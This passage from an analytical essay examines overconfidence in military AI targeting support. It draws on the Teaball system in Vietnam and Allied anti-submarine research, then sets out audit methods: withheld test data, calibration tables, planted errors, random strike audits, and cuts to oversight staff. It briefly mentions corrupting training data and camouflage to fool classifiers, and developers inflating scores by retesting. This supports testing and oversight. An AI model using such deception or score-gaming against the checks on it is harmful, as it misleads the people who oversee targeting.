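Teaball controllers followed the MiGs on an illuminated plastic board and radioed warnings to American pilots through a relay aircraft. The system also used American radar and a classified computer. Hankins puts the average processing delay at two minutes, far too long in a dogfight, so Teaball mainly gave early warning and the pilots decided how to respond.

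North Vietnam noticed almost immediately and kept its fighters on the ground for a week. Its ground controllers then pretended to be MiG pilots, hoping to send the Americans after nonexistent aircraft. American operators could detect this within 30 seconds, because a transmitter on the ground sounds different from one in the air. Next, MiGs took off in radio silence. But North Vietnam still had to tell its missile crews where the MiGs would be so they wouldn't shoot them down, and the Americans listened to those messages instead.

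### What explains the better kill ratio

The results improved sharply, though accounts differ on how much. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Teaball Tactic* (2008) counts all American aircraft, while Hankins counts Air Force F-4s.

| Account | MiGs destroyed per American aircraft lost, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *TEABALL* | 1.16 | 3.80 |
| Hankins | 0.6 (8 for 13) | 3.5 (21 for 6) |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | 0.8 (11 for 13) | 3.0 (30 for 10) |

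The ratio rose by a factor of three to six, depending mostly on the starting point. Using only June and July as the baseline makes the rise look larger, because those months were unusually bad. The Air Force built Teaball in response to those poor results, and some recovery was likely even without it.

Training is the main rival explanation. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine 2020) reports that in the last 13 months of major American operations, the Navy shot down 24 MiGs for two losses, while the Air Force shot down 48 for 24 losses. The Navy had set up its Top Gun school in late 1968 to train crews against aircraft that resembled MiGs. Angevine concludes that training was the key difference between the two services.

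That may well explain why the Navy did better over the year. But it is a poor explanation for the Air Force's improvement in August, because the Air Force did not create its first squadron of mock opponents until October.

Pilots may also have changed their habits. General John Vogt, who commanded the Seventh Air Force, gave two accounts that are hard to reconcile. Hankins quotes him as saying that the aircraft, situation and tactics were the same and that Teaball largely made the difference. But Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him as saying after the war that pilots had cut their radio chatter, practised against each other and given up the old four-aircraft formation. If pilots made these changes in the same weeks, they deserve some of the credit.

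Teaball's breakdowns offer better evidence, because losses with and without it can be compared within the same period. The radio relay often failed. Hankins says that five of the six losses came while Teaball was down, and Angevine says at least three and possibly four. Neither says how often it was down. Even three losses would be hard to attribute to luck if it was down 10% of the time, but three is the number expected by chance if it was down half the time.

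Teaball probably helped a great deal, but the kill ratio is too precise a measure of its effect. The ratio was also only a proxy for the mission's success. In *Against the MiGs in Vietnam*, Major General Alton Slay, who directed operations for the Seventh Air Force, says the aim was to protect the strike aircraft and any MiG kills were a bonus.

Kill claims were also open to inflation because each wing or separate squadron judged its own crews' claims, using a board of four to six members, according to a U.S. Air Force history. Similar claims had been wrong before. *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, published by From Balloons to Drones, calls the famous ten-to-one American kill ratio in Korea convincingly debunked. The count of American losses, the figure closest to the Air Force's aim, was the hardest to distort because everyone at the base knew which aircraft had not come back.

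### Scientists against the U-boats

Allied scientists in the Second World War had a similar advantage. They used records of past operations to recommend changes and then checked the results, a practice they called operational research. One of their main subjects was the hunt for German submarines, or U-boats.

A well-known example is the depth at which bombs dropped from aircraft were set to explode. HistoryNet gives their killing radius as about 20 feet. A bomb set for 75 feet could therefore damage a submarine only between about 55 and 95 feet down, and many of the submarines attacked from the air were nearer the surface. The scientists recommended 25 feet, which covered depths of about 5 to 45 feet. HistoryNet reports that air attacks became five times as lethal. The scientists could identify this simple change only because they knew how deep the targets were likely to be.

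The researchers also examined the effects of their own advice. In a study from spring 1944, described by Lancaster University, they found that the share of U-boats able to dive before an aircraft sighted them had fallen from 66% to between 10% and 35%, depending on visibility. They credited better camouflage and lookouts on the aircraft, but acknowledged that German crews might have become less well trained. The same caution would have helped in Laos, where Caine, in his Air Force report, treated a fall in the estimated tonnage as a sign of success.

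Counting sunken submarines was harder, because a damaged boat could dive and escape. After the First World War the British found that they had overcounted, and in the next war they demanded stronger evidence before recording a boat as sunk or probably sunk. When Italy surrendered, it published a list of its missing submarines. *Agreement Between Allied Assessments of Attacks on U-Boats and the Results Revealed* compares that list with 79 Allied claims and calls the agreement "excellent".

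Evidence from wrecks on the seabed is less favorable. *The Archaeology of First World War U-boat Losses in the English Channel* (McCartney, 2019) found that only 48% of 37 official British assessments from that war were correct, partly because staff had been too optimistic about reported attacks. *The Archaeology of Second World War U-boat Losses in the English Channel* (McCartney, 2020) put the figure at 57% for 33 U-boats sunk in the Channel in 1944 and 1945.

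These findings can be compatible with the good Italian result. An assessment may name the wrong boat or the wrong place even though a submarine did sink, and the Channel in the last year of the war may not have been typical. But the findings mean the Allies' success did not depend on assessing every attack correctly. Staff knew earlier claims had been too high and changed the rules of evidence.

### Why the truck war went differently

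Teaball and Task Force Alpha operated from the same base in the same year. Teaball's staff attended daily debriefings with the people who had led the previous day's mission, so a pilot who had received a bad warning could complain to the controllers responsible. The staff could also replay recordings of each fight. The officers who read Igloo White's printouts usually heard nothing about the trucks they reported.

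This supports the claim that feedback mattered, but better data may account for much of the difference. Teaball's operators were listening to the enemy's own radar reports, which were much better evidence than vibrations beside a road. Khe Sanh is a useful comparison because the Air Force's sensors used the same technology and worked well there, where movement was much easier to interpret.

Opponents adapted in both cases, so adaptation alone does not make a system's owners overconfident. Overconfidence seems to depend on whether the owners find out that the opponent has adapted. Teaball's operators discovered each trick quickly because North Vietnam had to keep communicating, whereas a truck driver on a road the Americans did not know about did not have to send anyone a message.

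Quick feedback was not always enough, either. Based on operational tests before the war, the radar-guided Sparrow missile was expected to hit 71% of the time. From 1965 to 1968, Angevine writes, American crews fired about 330 of them and shot down about 27 aircraft, a success rate of 8%. The testers had mostly used drones that flew high and did not manoeuvre, and many of the drones had artificially strong radar returns. When a missile failed, the testers blamed poor maintenance or a badly run test.

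Crews in combat could soon see whether a missile had worked. The Navy realised by 1968 that the Sparrow was unreliable, and Top Gun instructors told their students to prefer the heat-seeking Sidewinder. The Air Force had access to much the same evidence but never accepted that the Sparrow was ineffective. Its own versions of the Sidewinder were also poor, which may have made the Sparrow look better. The second premise should therefore also require that someone with authority is willing to act on the feedback.

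### The optimists' case

The strongest argument against predicting failure from the past record is that the technology has improved. Current AI models are far more capable than the computers at Nakhon Phanom. A model that can recognise a tank prevents a kind of misidentification that Igloo White's officers could hardly avoid. Drones and satellites can photograph many targets soon after a strike, whereas crews over Laos often saw nothing through the cloud. Most importantly, AI can compare records that no analyst has time to read.

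*V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, a newsletter Van Roo wrote about two weeks after the Minab strike, argues that a tool for checking targets would probably have caught the outdated entry behind the attack. Van Roo said that businesses already used similar tools but that nobody had built one for this purpose.

This makes the fourth premise the weakest. Earlier programmes mostly added more reports of the same kind, whereas outside records could supply the independent evidence those programmes lacked. But there seem to be no public figures on how many errors Central Command's new AI checks have caught.

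The benefit would also vary with the target. A school leaves public traces, but someone who wrongly appears on a list of suspected fighters may have nothing online that could clear him. Similarly, a photograph of a destroyed house can show the damage but not who was inside.

Greater capability can raise confidence as well as accuracy. Van Roo warns of a "Fluency Trap", in which a language model turns incomplete data into a confident answer and hides gaps that an ordinary database would leave visible. Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer who works with AI, argues in *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026) that flawed intelligence was a more likely cause of the Minab strike than AI, and that people still verify and approve targets. But he thinks AI recommendations can carry an "aura of probabilistic certainty" that encourages reviewers to agree rather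 than question.

The third premise is better supported than the fourth, at least for strikes on people and buildings. American civilian harm assessments have not examined the technology behind a strike, according to Airwars, and secrecy still keeps most outsiders from checking results. Armed forces could examine that technology and let more outsiders check results without any advance in AI.

### The comparison with people working alone

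Optimists also object that critics compare AI with perfection, when the relevant alternative is human staff without AI, whose record is poor. In 1943, the Eighth Air Force dropped only about a fifth of its bombs within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Guided weapons have largely solved the problem of accuracy, so the choice of target is now the main source of error. Van Roo cites research by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, who repeatedly traced civilian casualties to misidentification, outdated intelligence and overloaded staff. In 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of intelligence mistakes.

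This is a fair objection, and it applies to confidence as well as accuracy. The security officials who were right about 58% of the time when they said they were 90% sure were not using AI.

Driverless cars are Van Roo's main example of technology that people judge too harshly. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with injuries than a comparable benchmark for human drivers over 56.7 million miles. This safety record can be checked because a crash leaves a damaged vehicle and often an insurance claim, and the insurer Swiss Re found a similar improvement in injury claims. But Van Roo acknowledges that the targeting community has published nothing comparable.

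In its place, Van Roo offers a rough estimate. Suppose that 3–5% of targeting decisions lead to an incident in which civilians are hurt, and that a language model makes targeting 5–8% more accurate. Then 1,000 decisions would produce 30 to 50 incidents without the model and about two to four fewer with it:

30 × 0.05 = 1.5

50 × 0.08 = 4

Both percentages are assumptions. Even at the upper end, about 9% more strikes would cancel the gain, since 1 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 1.09. Van Roo accepts that greater precision can lead politicians to approve more strikes and wants researchers to measure total harm as well as harm per strike.

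People can also trust an AI system too much even when it outperforms them. Suppose staff working alone get 10% of targets wrong and know it. With AI they get 6% wrong but believe the figure is 1%. The lower error rate is a good reason to use the system, but staff may cut checks that would have caught many of the remaining errors. Comparing AI with human staff helps a force decide whether to adopt the system, but the force also needs to know the system's real error rate to decide how much checking to keep.

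### A prediction that could prove false

The cases support a conditional prediction better than a general one. Overconfidence is likely to be common where a force rarely learns who or what it hit, assesses its own results, and faces opponents who can change their behaviour unnoticed. If independent people check the results quickly and commanders act on what they find, overconfidence is likely to be small or short-lived. Teaball alone casts doubt on the broader prediction that AI decision support will fail because Igloo White did.

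| Use of AI | How errors come to light | Expected overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when an aircraft needs repair | A mechanic inspects the part | Small |
| Steering a drone into a vehicle at the front | Video from other drones, often within minutes | Brief, returning when the enemy changes its camouflage |
| Identifying incoming missiles | Quickly in a major war, rarely in peacetime | Large at first, then falling |
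| Recommending buildings from stored records | Someone visits the site or compares outside sources | Large without such checks |
| Scoring people as suspected fighters | Slowly, and often with disputes about who counts | Largest |

Arquilla reports that the US Air Force already uses AI successfully for maintenance and that Ukrainian operators let it complete some drone attacks. He is much more sceptical of its use in strategic bombing. This pattern fits the table, but it rests on one analyst's judgment of where AI is useful and does not measure anyone's confidence.

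The way to test the prediction is to see whether the gap between claimed and actual accuracy varies with the quality of the checking. Neither another strike like Minab nor a successful campaign would be enough to settle whether the prediction is right.

Two findings would count against the prediction. The first would be that, in several campaigns with little feedback, independent investigators examined a large random sample of people whom software had labelled 90% likely to be fighters and found that about 90% were. The old causes of overconfidence would then matter much less than the historical argument assumes. The second would be large overconfidence that lasted for years despite fast, independent checks. The Air Force's faith in the Sparrow comes close to this, unless its commanders' refusal to act on the evidence explains it.

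Changes within a single force would be even more informative, because many other conditions would stay the same. The gap should narrow after a force lets outsiders check its results and widen after it cuts its reviewers. If the gap did not change after the Pentagon reduced its civilian protection staff, for example, that would be evidence that overconfidence has other causes.

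## How overconfidence could be detected before and after strikes

In May 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told Congress that the Maven Smart System had more than 50,000 users. He said that, with a companion data platform, it had cut targeting times "from days into seconds" and helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) wrote that "the question now is not whether it works" but how to extend it to three million people. The statement does not include the number of those targets that were wrong. Several methods could produce that figure, but each needs different data and people can defeat all of them.

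### Tests on data the developers have not seen

Before anyone uses the software, testers can run it on unfamiliar cases and count the errors. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells American testers how to do this for AI-enabled systems. Developers train a model on one set of data, tune it on another and share a third with the testers. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves. It shares no examples with the others and must include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

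A test like this could have exposed the Air Force program that was correct about 25% of the time on a new sensor, if the test had included pictures taken from almost directly above. Under the manual, testers can also measure how closely their data resemble the training data and the places where forces will use the system. A good score means little if the test pictures are nearly the same as the training pictures.

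Testers must also try to deceive the software, for example by corrupting its training data or disguising objects so that it mislabels them. To test a truck classifier, they would paint stripes on trucks, cover them with netting and set out dummies. The resulting score holds only until the opponent finds another way to deceive the software, so it needs to be dated.

Developers can inflate their score on a withheld test by taking it many times, even if they never see the pictures. If 20 versions of a program are each right 90% of the time, the best of them will typically score about 94% on a 200-picture test through luck alone. Testers also have to match the base rate of military vehicles in the field, since a trial with too many will make the software look more reliable than it is.

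In his Small Wars Journal article, Branko Ruzic proposes giving specialist "red teams", which attack a system to find its faults, the power to block its deployment. He writes that program managers can currently acknowledge a red team's findings and field the system anyway as an "acceptable risk".

### Calibration tables and the Brier score

To find overconfidence, testers group the software's answers by stated confidence and check how many in each group were right. These results are invented:

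| Stated confidence | Nominations | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 104 | 52% |
| 70% | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| 90% | 200 | 140 | 70% |

This system assigns its nominations an average confidence of 70%, and 62% of them are correct. That average gap is modest, but a commander who strikes only the nominations marked 90% will get three times as many errors as expected.

The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, puts the whole comparison into one number. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and a lower score is better. A system that always says 90% and is right 70% of the time scores

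0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

If it said 70% instead, it would score

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

Both systems make the same mistakes, but their scores differ by 0.04, the square of the 20-point (0.2) overconfidence. A program that assigned a 50% probability to everything would also score 0.25, so by this measure the overconfident labels are no better than having no information.

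The score has a serious weakness for targeting because it can barely penalize overconfidence. A classifier that is right 95% of the time scores 0.0475 if it reports 95% confidence and 0.0499 if it reports 99.9%, even though the second figure is badly overconfident. A contractor can also lower the score by adding easy pictures to the test. Testers should therefore publish the table as well as the score, with separate tables for different conditions, such as open ground and tree cover.

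Checking high confidence labels takes a lot of data. If nominations marked 99% are really right 97% of the time, a test of 100 of them has about a one in five chance of finding no more than one error, which would make the 99% label look accurate.

Analysts often express confidence in words, and nobody can check how accurate those judgments are unless everyone uses the words in the same way. If one analyst writes "probable" at 55% and another at 85%, their "probable" judgments can't be scored together. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm told the Joint Staff to standardise its terms for certainty across operations and intelligence doctrine. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Joint Staff's changes may not meet the plan's intent. The Joint Staff asked the inspector general to delete that conclusion. In February 2026 the inspector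 general also issued an advisory urging standard terminology for targeting, but it is classified and has no redacted version.

Ruzic wants screens to show calibration alongside confidence, as in "92% confident with ±15% calibration error". Showing calibration is a good idea, but this format gives a range that goes above 100% and leaves the operator to guess the direction of the error. If past nominations labeled 92% confident were right 77% of the time, the screen could show 77% instead.

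### Planting errors in the queue

Once a system is in use, a supervisor can plant nominations known to be wrong among the real ones and see how many the reviewers reject. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

Say a supervisor plants 50 wrong nominations and reviewers catch 30 of them, or 60%. In the same week they also find 60 real errors. If real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, those 60 are about 60% of the total, and the number that got through is

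60 ÷ 0.6 − 60 = 40

With only 50 planted errors, the estimate is rough. The true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, so the reviewers could have missed between about 20 and 70 errors. Even the low figure would be important to a headquarters that had known only about the 60 errors its reviewers found.

Planting errors in the material under review tests the reviewers and their procedures, which a trial of the software alone cannot do. The test fails if the errors are too obvious or if reviewers learn that it is under way. Supervisors should copy real mistakes, such as an old database entry for a barracks that has become a clinic. Reviewers who check that entry only against the same database will always approve it, however careful they are, so the fault is in the procedure.

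Someone could bomb a target that was planted to test reviewers. To prevent this, the software would have to stop planted entries from leaving the review stage, and a second person would need to hold the list of them. Running the test on a training copy of the system is safer. Ruzic recommends exercises in which the AI gives plausible but flawed advice, so that operators learn when to override it. But trainees who expect a trick probably check more carefully than staff at the end of a night shift, so exercises are likely to overstate how many errors reviewers catch.

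The US Army restarted a red-team school in 2023, partly to help prevent mistaken identification of targets. Army officials later told the inspector general that they had halted funding for its instructors.

### What the software's own logs can reveal

Targeting software can record who approved each nomination, when, and on what evidence. These logs are cheap to collect but easy to misread.

If reviewers reject only 1% of real nominations, the nominations may be excellent or the reviewers may not be reading them. Planting errors in the list helps to distinguish the two. If the reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors, the list is probably good, but if they catch only 10%, they are probably approving it with little scrutiny.

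Average review time can be just as misleading. If 99 reviews take 20 seconds each and one takes five hours, the average is over three minutes. It is more useful to log the share of reviews that took less than a minute, although this figure can be too low if reviewers leave files open while they are away.

The age of the evidence behind a nomination matters most for buildings. If 2% of sites change their use each year, the chance that an entry has gone out of date after ten years is

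1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

The log should record when someone last confirmed the building's use, because the latest photograph may be much more recent. At Minab, the old label remained in place through several reviews. The log should also record what the person checked, because a clerk can make an entry look current just by opening and saving it.

Logs of disagreement between sources can reveal whether they are really independent. Two independent sources that each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time should disagree in

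2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

of cases. If a log shows disagreement in only 2% of cases, the sources are either much better than anyone thought or copying from the same place. Headquarters staff might well take the 2% as good news. Analysts can also hide disagreement by settling it before they enter anything. Ruzic proposes contracts that require unalterable logs of sensor readings and model inputs, which would at least preserve the evidence as it was before people tidied it up.

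### Random audits of strikes

The most direct check after strikes is to draw a random sample and have people who did not run the strikes find out what was at each target. The sample has to come from the full list, including strikes already recorded as successes. Investigating only the cases that drew complaints will overstate the error rate, and letting the command pick the cases will probably understate it.

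Even a clean result leaves room for many errors. If 1% of nominations are wrong, the chance of checking 300 at random and finding no errors is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Investigators who find no errors in 300 cases still cannot confidently rule out an error rate of 1%, which would mean 130 wrong targets among 13,000. When a check finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate. To lower that limit to 0.1%, or about 13 wrong targets, investigators would have to check 3,000 cases and find no errors.

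An audit that does find errors is easier to use. If 15 of the 300 are wrong, the best estimate of the overall error rate is 5%, or 650 targets, with a plausible range of about 400 to 1,050. Even the low end would disprove a claim of 99% accuracy.

Auditors also need evidence from outside the system. The Maven Smart System hosts tools, many of them AI-enabled, for tasks that include post-strike assessment, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. If the same software nominates a building as a target and later helps assess the strike, an error in the building's stored description could affect both the nomination and the assessment.

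The United States already has some of the records an audit would need. The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) runs a repository of strike records, including mission reports and full-motion video from Central Command and Africa Command. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the goal is to collect all strike information, partly so that staff can check the tools that predict weapons' effects. That check is narrower than an audit of targets, because a bomb can do the predicted damage to the wrong building. But auditors could draw a random sample from these records and look for independent evidence about each site. The repository is also connected to a Defense Intelligence Agency database, so they would need to avoid checking information from that database against itself.

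### Casualty records and enemy stocks

Outside groups such as Airwars keep their own lists of incidents in which civilians died. Matching these with a force's records by date and place can reveal incidents that the force missed. It can also give a rough idea of how many both sides missed. If the military lists 40 incidents, an outside group lists 60, and 30 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

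40 × 60 ÷ 30 = 80

The two lists together contain 70 incidents, so about ten are on neither. This estimate assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. But a strike in a city is more likely to reach both lists than one in a remote valley, so the estimate is probably too low. Outsiders can also blame the wrong air force or mistake a fighter for a civilian, so each match needs checking.

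The comparison requires someone to receive the outside list. After the United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send its records to Southern Command and learned that the command had no way to handle such reports, according to The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon told Airwars to send them to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was losing its staff.

Balance checks compare claimed losses with what an opponent had before and after a campaign:

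most it can have lost = starting stock + deliveries − number seen afterwards

Suppose an army starts with 300 tanks and receives 50 more, and the air force bombing it claims to have destroyed 250. The army should have 100 left. If satellites later count 220, it can have lost at most 130, so the air force overclaimed by at least 120. This conclusion holds even if the starting figure is fairly far off. If the army really started with 350 tanks, it can have lost at most 180, still 70 fewer than claimed.

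The check is much better at exposing exaggeration than at ruling it out. Counting more tanks than expected is strong evidence of inflated claims, unless some are dummies or repaired wrecks, but counting fewer proves little because the rest may be hidden in barns. The check also depends on knowing how many vehicles were delivered, which American analysts gave up trying to establish for the trucks in Laos. For an insurgent group that recruits in secret, uncertainty about its initial size alone may make the calculation useless.

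### What American rules require

The rules cover testing before use better than checking afterwards. The table draws on the 2024 manual and the legal requirements that the inspector general describes.

| Check | Rule | What is public about practice |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld and unfamiliar test data | Required | No results for Maven |
| Tests against deception | Required | No results for Maven |
| Calibration | Not among the example metrics, which are accuracy, precision and recall | No tables for targeting systems |
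| Detecting changes in data after fielding | Required | No results for Maven |
| Receiving outside reports of civilian deaths | Law requires a public way to submit them | No mechanism at Southern Command in early 2026 |
| Sharing lessons from civilian harm | Required by law | The Army stopped funding the database meant to hold them |

The manual focuses on classifiers and similar models. As issued, it does not apply to generative AI, so it would not cover the language model reportedly running inside Maven. The test office plans to overhaul its manuals, which may close this gap. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports earlier testing, while developers are still building a system.

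Maven also combines several systems. Wood and colleagues argue that testing and assurance must fit the particular system, and they treat software that processes intelligence separately from software that nominates targets. The manual likewise tells testers to consider each model and the combined result. A good score for spotting vehicles in drone video would not justify trusting a ranked list of buildings.

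NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for testing and assurance throughout a system's life. They are general commitments and don't specify how many strikes members should audit.

### The offices that do the checking

Rules are less useful if staff don't have time to apply them. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports to Congress and the defense secretary on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. According to Military Times (2025), Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that his memo projected savings of $300 million a year.

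The size of the cut depends on the starting point. Defense News reported 126 authorised civilian posts before the cut, while the table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, GAO, adds up to 89 posts in May 2025. GAO's total fell to 30 in June and rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because entries were merged, which does not necessarily mean less scrutiny.

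GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Some now oversee weapons outside their expertise, according to *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026). By February 2026 the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster route into service. Congress had also asked the office to report on how the reorganisation affected testing, but the office had not done so by May, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026).

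The office's results are a reason to keep it. It judged the testing adequate in 16 of the 26 evaluations it reported for 2025, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The proportions were similar in the previous nine years, so the shortfalls predate the cuts. Common causes included fielding systems early without operational testing and testing versions that differed from the ones troops received. The report has no separate entry for Maven, which became a program of record only after the period the report covers.

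William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, thinks the office gets much of its influence from publicity. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, he says the press picks up the office's annual report and Congress pays attention, which makes everyone more accountable. The Air Force's own testers may lack the clout to get a fault fixed.

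The offices that examine civilian harm have shrunk too. Just Security explains that the 2022 plan required every combatant command to have staff who assess such harm. The Civilian Protection Center once had about 30 staff, but in 2025 the Army folded it into other policy offices, according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025). Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, cite press reports that about 90% of the civilian harm mission is gone.

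The inspector general was more cautious, finding that the Pentagon had made progress by February 2025 but had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by the end of September 2025, and that it may not be complying with its own legally required policy. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that the department had appointed the official the law requires and that the center still had full-time staff, but the inspector general did not accept this as a full answer.

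The plan's progress reports repeated an old weakness, because each part of the Pentagon entered its own progress into a tracking tool. One official called the data incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff said it had checked the entries for the commands, but the inspector general could not confirm this because officials refused access to the tool.

### When the truth is out of reach

In wartime, investigators often cannot visit a target. The Intercept (2026) reported in May that the top American commander in the Iran war had said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals.

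For this reason, audits will probably be incomplete, but they are still worth doing. If investigators confirm 234 of 300 targets, find six wrong and cannot settle 60, the error rate in the sample is somewhere between 2% and 22%, and they should report both ends of the range. That range would discredit a claimed error rate of one in a thousand, but it could not settle a claim of one in ten. The unsettled cases probably differ from the rest, so a low error rate for buildings would not show that the rate was also low for people whom software had scored as fighters.

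Some evidence is also easier to get than the objection implies. Within days, journalists established a good deal about the school in Minab from satellite pictures and public web pages. The Army's database could have held similar reports from many sites, and ending its funding was a choice.

Some judgments are harder to check, and Pfaff explains why with a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between "puzzles", which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and "mysteries", which have no objectively correct solution. Whether a building was a school is a puzzle, even if nobody can find out this year. An audit can't settle a mystery, and whether bombing the building would have weakened the enemy's will may be one. Staff can reduce the problem by replacing vague predictions with ones they can check. For example, "70% likely that this brigade will be south of the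 river by Friday" is much easier to score than "The enemy intends to withdraw".

### Whether audits slow operations

Many of these checks don't delay strikes, because software keeps the logs automatically and audits start afterward. Auditing 300 cases at 20 hours each would take 6,000 hours, or about one year of work for three people. That averages 28 minutes per target across 13,000 targets. Adding fifty planted errors to a thousand nominations would increase reviewers' work by about 5%.

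Testing a system before fielding it causes delay, and so does checking a target a second time. Ruzic argues that a disaster would cause a longer delay, because a force that hits its allies with an untested system may have to stop using it for months. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure either delay, and a commander facing an attack next week may reasonably accept a system with known gaps. Officials at the Joint Staff and the combatant commands made the more practical argument to the inspector general that misidentified targets waste munitions and take staff away from their normal duties, so a check that prevents them can save time.

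The acceptable delay depends on the target. A rocket launcher may drive off within minutes, so most of the checking has to happen beforehand, in software trials and operator practice. A building on a prewar target list will usually still be there the next day, which leaves time to recheck its entry, and that entry may not have been reviewed for years.
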